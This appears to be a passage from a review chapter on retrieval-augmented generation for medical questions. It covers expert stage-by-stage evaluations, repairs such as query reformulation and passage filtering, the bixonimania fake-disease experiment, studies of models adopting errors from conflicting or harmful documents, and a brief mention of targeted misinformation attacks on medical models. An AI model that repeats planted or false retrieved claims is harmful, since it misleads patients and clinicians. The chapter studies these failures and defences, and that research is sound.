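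| Method, all with GPT-OSS-120B | All questions | Hardest questions | Ten longest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt, newest first | 75.8% | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Repeated search | 75.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Repeated search with written instructions | 79.0% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| Agent with the same instructions | 80.1% | 66.9% | 76.9% |

The instructions covered how to approach each type of question and which document to rely on when two disagree. The agent could also plan its searches, look up laboratory values and use calculators for staging. Its advantage on the longest records was large but was based on ten patients. With two of the five models, it had no clear advantage over repeated search.

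In one run, 12.2% of the agent's answers were wrong, close to the 13.6% of questions on which the oncologists disagreed. But 57.8% of the agent's errors could have changed a clinical decision, compared with 18.8% of the disagreements. An average score can therefore make a system like this look closer to expert performance than it is.

### Old copies, wrong patients and private data

A search system will retrieve an outdated protocol as readily as a current one. Vollmer and colleagues ran their last tests in July 2026 on the March 2021 version of the guideline, and their reference answers came from the same version. That is a reasonable way to measure retrieval, but it can't show whether the advice is out of date. If a hospital leaves old editions in the collection, the model may receive both the old and the current advice.

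The most serious error in searching patient records is to answer from another patient's notes. Reports on two patients with the same disease can have almost identical wording, so text similarity can't tell the patients apart. The software has to filter the records by patient before it ranks passages, rather than rely on the model to detect a mismatch.

Dates need similar care. Moll and colleagues stored the patient, document type and date with each passage, and their instructions gave priority to the latest document and to treatments actually given over those planned. This can still fail because doctors often copy old text into new notes, so a drug that a patient stopped taking two years ago can appear under yesterday's date.

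Privacy limits which models a hospital can use. The Munich researchers ran everything on the hospital's own equipment because its rules did not allow them to send records to outside companies. Their results therefore don't show how frontier models would perform. In Essen, the researchers replaced names and other identifying details with substitutes and published only models trained on the altered text. This lowered the German version's mean average precision only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25. A search index and a log of retrieved passages both contain text copied from the records, so they need the same protection as the originals. The search should also enforce existing access rights, or a clerk could use it to read notes that the record system would not let them open.

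The hospital that runs the system has to maintain the collection, because the model's developer has no access to it and a medical society that publishes a guideline doesn't know who still holds an old copy. For each protocol, the responsible department should name a clinician who approves new versions and withdraws old ones. Technical staff then have to convert and split the new text, rebuild the index and rerun a fixed set of test questions. The department also has to update the reference answers, or the test will count answers based on the old protocol as correct.

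## Where retrieval fails, stage by stage: the Yale expert evaluation

Most studies of medical retrieval score only the final answer, so they can't show whether an error came from the search or the model. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge the search, the citations and the answers separately. The researchers, based mainly at Yale, collected 80,482 judgments. They later revised the paper, which now includes more models and some changed figures.

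### What the experts judged

Patients had asked doctors half of the study's 200 questions on an online consultation service, and the other half came from a question bank for the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers.

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a conventional RAG system. It used the MedCPT embedding model to search the same four sources as MIRAGE, plus about 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. The top 16 passages went into the prompt, and the models could also cite sources from memory.

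The unit of measurement was the *must-have statement*, a single fact that an adequate answer has to contain. For example, if a patient asks what a "non-reactive" hepatitis A antibody test means, the answer must say that the result indicates no current or recent infection, but it doesn't have to say how long antibodies last after an infection. For the patient questions, the must-have statements were already marked in physicians' answers. For the examination questions, GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations. There were 1,924 statements in total.

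The experts compared each retrieved passage with every must-have statement for its question. A passage counted as relevant only if it contained information that at least one of the statements required, so an article about the right disease could still be irrelevant. Two of the measures apply to a single question and its top *k* passages:

$$\text{Precision@}k=\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top }k}{k}$$

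$$\text{Coverage@}k=\frac{\text{must-have statements supported by the top }k}{\text{all must-have statements}}$$

Miss@*k* is the share of questions for which none of the top *k* passages is relevant. Suppose a question has five must-have statements and four retrieved passages. If one passage supports the first two statements, another supports only the second and the other two support none, Precision@4 is 50% and Coverage@4 is 40%.

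### An average question

The table follows an average question through the system. The counts are approximate because they come from multiplying published averages.

| Per question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Must-have statements | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Passages retrieved | 16 | 16 |
| Relevant passages among them | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Must-have statements these passages support | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Relevant passages the model cites | 1.7 | 1.0 |
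| Must-have statements the cited passages support | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The largest loss occurs during the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the 16 passages together covered 40.7% of the must-have statements (33% in the paper's first version). Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly and increased the share of irrelevant text.

GPT-4o then cited only about half of the relevant passages, and Llama about a quarter. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were relevant. A model can use a passage without citing it, though, so citations are an imperfect record of what influenced an answer.

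The averages include the 31% of questions for which the search found nothing relevant. The remaining questions averaged about five relevant passages each. The search did worse on examination questions, finding nothing relevant for 37% of them, compared with 25% of patient questions. Coverage was 27.8% for examination questions and 53.6% for patient questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the detail in examination questions. A long case history includes vital signs and past illnesses that have little to do with the answer, and a single embedding has to represent all of it.

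### What retrieval did to the answers

Both models did slightly worse with retrieval on every measure. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that are correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
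| Correct choices on 308 examination questions | −0.6 | −3.6 |

GPT-4o's share of error-free answers fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, although the accuracy of its individual statements barely changed. A small change in accuracy can have this effect because the experts checked about 20 statements per answer, and one error failed the whole answer. If each of 20 statements has an independent 98% chance of being right, 67% of answers will contain no error, compared with 54% if the chance is 97%.

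The six-point fall is 12 answers out of 200. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and its wording varies somewhat at random, so a second run could give a different figure. The margin of error would be about nine points if the two sets of answers were unrelated samples. It is smaller because both conditions used the same questions, but by an unknown amount. The experts also agreed only moderately on factual errors (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.76 on the relevance of passages. The evidence that conventional RAG failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence for a loss of any particular size.

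Kim and colleagues then grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to their supporting evidence. The table shows how many statements in each group the models included without and with retrieval.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

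The top two rows partly reflect how the groups were formed. A model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it, so the "cited" group would look better even if the passages had no effect. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because only the search determined which statements belong there. In that row, Llama left out many facts that it had stated correctly without documents, seemingly because it wrote about what the passages contained instead. The row holds about 59% of all must-have statements, so it accounts for most of Llama's loss of completeness.

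Irrelevant passages may also have caused false statements. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Some of these differences may arise because questions for which the search returns irrelevant passages are also harder to answer.

### How a passage leads an answer astray

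A patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg of ibuprofen, the drug in Advil, as the standard single dose for adults, and GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose. None of those studies had set out to find the safest dose. The US label advises starting with a single 200 mg tablet.

In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 in a context that didn't match the patient's. Both errors involve an accurate number from a real source, so a reader who checked only whether the number appeared in the passage would miss them.

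Other passages led the models to answer a different question. Without retrieval, both models answered a question about how long this year's flu usually lasts by explaining how long a person stays ill. With retrieval, they described the length of the flu season instead. For a question about whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the fictional character. More than half of the passages in the collection came from Wikipedia, which helps explain the mix-up. A search restricted to medical sources would probably have avoided it.

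### When the right passage is there

Better search would not solve the whole problem. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, picked 100 research questions for which every search method they tried had found enough information to answer, according to a language model that judged the passages. They then tested five open models on them, and repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. These are the results with keyword search (BM25):

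| Model | No documents | Relevant passages | Relevant passages plus 20 unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The Llama models made good use of relevant passages, but the Qwen models gained nothing from them, possibly because the judging model accepted passages that did not really settle the question. Adding the unrelated documents made all five models do worse than they did with no documents. The average prompt in the Yale study had a similar mixture, with 12 or 13 irrelevant passages out of 16.

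Across ten sets of questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than a point or two, and that it often lowered small models' scores on multiple-choice tests. But the scores they report without retrieval look too high, which would hide real gains. They report 83.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, while Kim and colleagues report 67.2%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues judged written answers mainly by overlap with the wording of a reference answer, which is a weak measure of medical accuracy. They did not test any frontier models.

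### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues tried to fix both the search and the choice of evidence, using two methods that already existed.

In the first, query reformulation, the model reasons through the question step by step and drafts an answer, and the system searches with this draft instead of the question. For a long case history, the draft leaves out incidental details and names the likely diagnosis. For a short question, it adds medical terms that the patient did not use. On MedQA questions, the share of passages that a trained filter rated as relevant rose from 13% to 32%. Because the ratings came from a filter, this increase is less certain than the experts' figures.

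The second repair, the filter, is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that takes the question and one passage and outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the passage contains supporting evidence. Kim and colleagues trained it on the experts' verdicts for 3,200 question-passage pairs. In cross-validation, where each test used pairs held back from training, the filter kept 65.7% of the relevant passages, and 59.2% of the passages it kept were relevant.

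For the average question, the filter would cut the 16 passages to about four. Two or three of those would be relevant, but one relevant passage would be lost. Without the training, Llama's choices were clearly worse, and GPT-4o kept only 32.4% of the relevant passages.

After both steps, the model answers the original question using the passages that remain. The paper calls the combination *enhanced RAG*. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of examination questions, with 32 passages retrieved before filtering.

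| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Conventional RAG | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Filter only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| Query reformulation only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Both | 60.5% | 68.6% |

The smaller model benefited from both repairs, gaining 6.6 points in total (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.6). For the larger model, reformulation alone did almost as well as the two combined. The gains also varied by test. The smaller model gained 12 points on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance examinations, but only about one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The larger model lost two points on MMLU-Pro.

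With reformulation, a mistake in the draft becomes part of the search. In one case the patient had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model's first guess was wrong and the search followed it. Passages about the wrong disease can then seem to confirm the mistake. The filter offers little protection because it was trained to recognise useful passages, not to check the diagnosis behind a search. Searching with both the draft and the patient's original symptoms might help, but Kim and colleagues found that the two together often exceeded the search model's length limit. Running two separate searches and merging the results would avoid that problem.

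### Nine models, from weak to strong

Kim and colleagues compared conventional and enhanced RAG in nine models on 2,374 examination questions. They also tested four of the models on 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the medical journal JAMA, which are published cases with a question about each patient. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Examinations: alone | Conventional | Enhanced | JAMA: alone | Conventional | Enhanced |
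|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | | | |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | | | |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | | | |
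| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Conventional RAG lowered the examination scores of six of the nine models. Enhanced RAG scored higher than conventional RAG for all nine, but the two strongest models still scored about a point lower with it than with no retrieval. In a straight-line fit to the nine results, the benefit of enhanced RAG falls by 2.7 points for every ten points of accuracy without retrieval and reaches zero at about 78% accuracy. That threshold applies only to these tests and this system.

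The pattern fits the arithmetic for MIRAGE, in which retrieval fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of models that check biomedical claims, calls these effects rescue and distraction. Without documents, GPT-5.4 got 17.5% of the examination questions wrong. If conventional RAG rescued a fifth of those, it must also have spoiled about 7% of the right answers, because accuracy fell by 2.6 points overall.

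The repairs recovered most of what GPT-5.4 had lost with conventional RAG, including four of the five points lost on the JAMA cases. The remaining passages may not have helped, though, because a filter that removes most of the text brings the system closer to having no retrieval, and that alone would raise its score. The final one-point loss is too small to interpret with confidence. For the two Llama models, the margin of error on the examination questions was about two points either way.

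The last test used records of 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale's hospitals. Enhanced RAG raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B listed the right diagnosis first from 44.2% to 54.7%, and raised the 70B model's share from 58.7% to 64.0%. In a blinded comparison, clinicians also found the top three diagnoses appropriate somewhat more often with enhanced RAG. But they reviewed only 40 cases, and the confidence intervals were wide. Even a single rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points in a sample that small. The experts' stage-by-stage review of new JAMA cases also covered only a small subset. The blinded comparison is encouraging, but the evidence that enhanced RAG would benefit dermatology patients rests mainly on the automatic scores.

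### Whether strong models still need retrieval

GPT-5.4 did better without retrieval on both kinds of test, and newer models presumably have more medical knowledge. But this may not mean that the best models no longer need retrieval.

Kim and colleagues reply that retrieval should matter most for new, local or patient-specific information, and that their tests contain little of it. This is plainly true of the examination questions. The JAMA cases are published, so some may have been in the models' training data. The dermatology records are unpublished, but hospital rules prevented testing GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on them, so no frontier model was tested on cases that could not have been in its training data.

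Other studies support the reply. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that did worse with retrieval even after the repairs, were also tested on patients' records at Stanford. Cahoon and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, given the patient's latest notes, included about 74% of the needed facts, close to GPT-5.4's score. Neither model could have known those facts without the notes. GPT-5.4 couldn't find the treatment plan for one patient's first episode of an irregular heartbeat, because the note was too old to fit in the prompt. Models also need to be given recent information, as GPT-5.6 Luna's large gain from web search showed earlier.

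The reply explains why these tests can't show that retrieval is useless for strong models, but it doesn't show that the repaired system would handle new or local information well. Query reformulation starts from what the model learned in training, so a model trained on an old guideline may draft an answer with the old treatment and then search for evidence about that treatment. The filter was trained to recognise passages that support an answer, not to prefer the newer of two guidelines. Nobody has yet tested the repaired system on revised guidelines or on a hospital's own protocols.

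For established medical knowledge, the results give a hospital with a frontier model little reason to add a conventional search of the general literature to improve accuracy, though it may still want one so that doctors can check the sources. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers has more to gain if it also improves the queries and filters the results.

### Deciding when to search

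Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who use strong models first test whether retrieval helps on a small set of questions. Such a test would detect a large effect, such as Llama's gain of ten points on the dermatology records, but would probably miss a loss of one or two points, since even 2,374 questions left a margin of error of about two points for the Llama models. A developer could learn more from a small set by checking which answers changed and whether the passages caused the changes.

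A system could also decide for each question whether to search. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes one that searches only when the model seems uncertain at a step of its reasoning. It skipped the search for 230 of 600 questions. This avoids adding irrelevant passages when the model can already answer correctly, but it depends on the model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A model that gives an outdated dose with high confidence might never trigger a search.

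Well-timed retrieval can't make up for a poor collection either. In tests on 500 JAMA questions, *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* found the same two problems as the Yale study. Its textbooks often lacked the detailed facts a reasoning step needed, and some retrieved passages were on the right subject but did not resolve the model's uncertainty.

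## An invented disease, and other false or conflicting sources

Better queries and filters can raise the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, but a relevant passage can still be false. The best-known example involves an invented eye condition.

### The bixonimania papers

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (2026), Osmanovic Thunström said the aim was to show students how information travels from the web into chatbots' answers. The team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

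The preprints were obvious jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. According to one methods section, the entire paper was made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe bixonimania as real |
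| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* cites bixonimania as a real condition |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

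In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the researcher had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Neither account reports how many questions the team asked or how often the disease came up, so the case shows that such an error can happen but not how common it is.

The *Cureus* article was *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe dark circles spent more hours in front of screens. In discussing this finding, the article described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited one of the fake papers. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots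 more likely to treat the disease as real, but gave no figures.

The server has taken down both preprints. The page for the second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), shows only the title, the invented authors and a notice that the content was fabricated.

### Search or training

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers mainly to their training data, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Chatbots can also search the web, according to the interview. False claims from these two sources need different remedies. A search engine can drop a withdrawn page within days, but a false claim learned in training may persist until the developer trains a new model.

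The earliest answers probably came from search, since a model in public use in April 2024 would hardly have had time to train on a blog post from mid-March. ChatGPT could already search Bing, and Gemini could use Google's results, as Wu, Wu and Zou note in *ClashEval* (2024). Because no genuine document contained the invented word "bixonimania", a search for it could return only the team's own texts, with nothing to contradict them. The jokes may not have reached the models, because models often answer from search snippets, which would rarely include a paper's methods or acknowledgements.

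It is unknown whether later answers drew on training data or on search. A model trained in 2025 could have learned the word from the preprints or the *Cureus* article, although models usually retain little from a handful of documents. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to show which source was used, but neither account reports such a test. The results would be harder to interpret now, because newer training data also contains articles about the hoax. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment. They may have found the new coverage through search, or their developers may have intervened.

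### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

The chatbots had no earlier knowledge of bixonimania that could conflict with the fake papers. A model has usually already learned something about a real drug or disease, and a retrieved document may contradict it. If a document gives a different dose from the one the model learned, the difference alone does not show whether the document is wrong or the recommended dose has changed.

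*ClashEval* measured how models handle such conflicts. Wu and colleagues collected nearly 1,300 questions, each with a document that contained the answer. Of these questions, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. The others covered news, sports records, dates, names and places. The researchers altered the answer in each document, multiplying each dose by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10, and replacing names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

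Six models answered each question without a document and then with the different versions of the document. The table covers the cases in which either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Model right, document wrong: kept its answer | Model right, document wrong: adopted the error | Model wrong, document right: adopted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
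| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All these models are now old. GPT-4o was among the strongest at the time, yet it replaced a correct answer with a false one about twice as often as Claude Opus did. The two were equally good at accepting corrections, so Claude Opus was not simply ignoring the documents.

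Models were less likely to adopt an error in a document the further it was from their own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. UpToDate's figure was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer without a document was 20 mg. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted the document's figure when it was 30 mg, the correct dose, or 45 mg, which is 50% too high. A plausibility check can catch a misplaced decimal point but offers little protection against a moderate error.

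The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to the tokens of that answer. For every ten-point increase in this probability, the chance that the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This behaviour is sensible when more confident answers are more accurate, but that may not be true for advice that a guideline has since revised.

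Following the document is still a reasonable default. GPT-4o answered 57.8% of the dose questions correctly alone and 86.3% with the correct document. If a share *w* of the documents contains a wrong dose, its accuracy is roughly

$$(1-w)\times 0.863 + w\times 0.578\times 0.327$$

where 0.327 is how often it kept a right answer when the document was wrong. On these figures, retrieval improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the documents are wrong. The estimate is rough, since the 0.327 covers all six subjects. It also treats all errors as equal, although an overdose can do far more harm than a missing answer.

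### Abstracts that disagree with one another

A search of the medical literature often returns several studies with different findings. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle such differences, using the official Australian patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines. The models answered six standard questions about each medicine, such as how to take it and what side effects it has. For each question, they were given five PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They did not see the leaflets, which served as the reference answers.

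For each question, a program compared the abstracts sentence by sentence to find contradictions. When two sentences were similar enough, a classifier estimated the probability that they conflicted. Each abstract's contradiction score depended on its strongest conflict with each of the others. The models then answered from the abstracts that best matched the question, from the most contradictory ones, or from the least contradictory ones. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet.

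| Model | Best match | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B (medical) | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the score by 18.2% on average, but the figures in their table give an average of about 12%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradictions can explain only a small part of the loss. The rest probably occurred because the abstracts in both sets matched the question less well.

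Word overlap is also a weak measure of medical accuracy, and only 1,074 of the medicines had any abstracts. The study is therefore modest evidence that contradictions do harm, and it tested no frontier models.

Javadi and colleagues also found that the share of abstracts with high contradiction scores rose steadily after 2000, reaching about half or more of those published since 2010. They attribute this to the growth of research and the overturning of earlier consensus. Longer abstracts could also contribute, since they contain more sentences that might conflict. Either way, limiting a retrieval system to recent papers would not remove the contradictions.

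### Harmful pages and leading questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages and stronger models. Each of its 49 questions is about whether a treatment works, and 22 concern COVID-19. Human assessors had already labelled pages for each question as helpful or harmful, depending largely on whether the page agreed with the medical consensus. Each model answered with no document or with a single page. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the answer reached the correct conclusion.

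These are the shares of correct answers for the 27 questions on other treatments, when the user's wording already leaned towards the truth:

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 96.5% | 32.0% |

GPT-5 is much newer than the models in *ClashEval*, yet one bad page made it wrong more than half the time. A single bad page with no evidence against it is close to a worst case. When the retrieved material also included helpful evidence, the models could remain accurate.

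The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that safety training is the reason. If so, the protection may not extend to obscure subjects that developers did not think to cover.

The researchers also varied the wording of each question. A user might say that a doctor recommended the treatment and ask how it works, or might say, "I don't believe that. Right?" The doubt is misleading when the treatment works, as dupilumab does for eczema, and the doctor's supposed recommendation is misleading when it does not. With no document, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time when the wording leaned towards the truth, 88.9% when it was neutral and 66.7% when it leaned the wrong way. The highest and lowest figures differ by only seven questions out of 27, but GPT-5 also did worst with misleading wording.

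A helpful page almost removed the effect of misleading wording in the question, raising GPT-4.1's score to 93.0% and GPT-5's to 98.7%. Good retrieval can protect users from their own assumptions as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Retracted papers and clinics that sell treatments

Most poor sources are not jokes or inventions. A retracted paper, for example, may describe real patients and still contain a serious error. The *Cureus* article is a mild example, since its one false sentence does not make its measurements of 250 patients wrong. But a search system would have had good reason to treat that sentence as reliable, because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and a free archive of medical papers.

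Retractions are also slow and rare. *Cureus* took 16 months to retract this article. By the end of April 2026, *Cureus* had retracted 227 of the 108,394 articles it had published, or 0.2%. That figure does not count any articles with serious errors that nobody has reported. A hospital that downloaded a paper before it was retracted may still have a copy with no warning on it.

Commercial pages are a more common problem. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. Many private clinics sell stem-cell treatments for these conditions without good evidence that they work. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments and only 3.7% to government and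 other public institutions.

| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Such large differences suggest that developers can probably reduce commercial links through their choice of search engine and the way they rank results.

About a sixth of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in more searches, a tactic that can evidently get pages into chatbots' answers too.

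The study counted links but did not measure the accuracy of the answers. A chatbot could correctly answer that stem cells do not cure Alzheimer's disease and still link to a clinic. Even then, the link could do harm by sending a worried parent or patient to a seller. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) describes a separate study of accuracy, which found problems in half of the answers that five popular chatbots gave to health questions with clear evidence behind them.

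People can also deliberately corrupt a model's training or its document collection. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) found that the resulting errors can spread beyond the original false claim.

### Defences and their limits

A system can screen documents before the model receives them. The table applies five common rules to the sources described above.

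| Rule | The fake preprints | The *Cureus* article | Stem-cell clinics' pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out preprints | Removes them | No effect | No effect |
| Leave out businesses that sell treatments | No effect | No effect | Removes them |
| Leave out retracted or withdrawn papers | Removes them only after withdrawal | Removes it only after March 2026 | No effect |
| Prefer recent documents | Would have favoured them in 2024 | Would have favoured it in 2024 | Depends on the page |
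| Prefer stronger types of study | May favour the second one | Ranks it low | Ranks them low |

Source selection is the most effective of these rules, but it also removes useful material. The earliest evidence in a new epidemic often appears in preprints, and a drug company's website may hold the current prescribing information for its product. A small collection that hospital staff have approved avoids much of this difficulty but covers fewer questions.

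Retraction checks take little work, because PubMed labels retracted papers and software can read the label. The system has to repeat the check regularly and keep the label with every passage it takes from a paper. It also needs to check what a paper cites. The *Cureus* article's statement about bixonimania relied on a fake preprint, so a system that counted both as independent sources would have wrongly concluded that one confirmed the other.

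Dates help a system choose between two editions of the same guideline, but they are a poor way to choose between conflicting studies, because a small new trial does not overturn a careful review of twenty older ones. For that, the system needs to grade the evidence, for instance by ranking systematic reviews above single trials and trials above case reports. But software that grades a study by its title or abstract relies entirely on the paper's own description of the study. The title of the second bixonimania preprint described it as a randomised controlled trial, which is normally among the strongest kinds of evidence.

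*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts. Existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when both used familiar clinical language.

Other defences change how the model weighs a document. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each setting, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted errors from 61% to about 21%. It also raised the rate at which the model rejected correct documents from 4% to about 17%. In medicine, some rejected documents would be new guidelines that contradict the model's confident but outdated answer. The method also requires token probabilities,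 which not every developer provides.

Adding more documents to the prompt reduced errors but had a similar drawback. With four extra documents, GPT-4o adopted the error in 38% of cases instead of 58%. Claude Opus improved less, from 29% to 24%, and its accuracy with a correct document in the prompt fell from 94% to 84%.

When good sources disagree, the safest answer may be to report the disagreement, with the date and type of each source, and let the doctor decide. Zhao and colleagues showed in their review that few researchers have tested how systems handle such conflicts.

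## Whether cited sources support the answer

Showing a doctor the sources and letting the doctor decide works only if the sources support the answer, but a reference list looks equally convincing whether or not they do.

### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built an automated test called SourceCheckup. The results below come from the February 2024 preprint. *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2025. The test has five steps:

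1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page. The researchers used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors, which gave 1,200 questions.
2. The model being tested answers briefly and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence that gives the rate of iron overload disease for men and for women becomes two statements.
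4. A program downloads the cited pages.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it.

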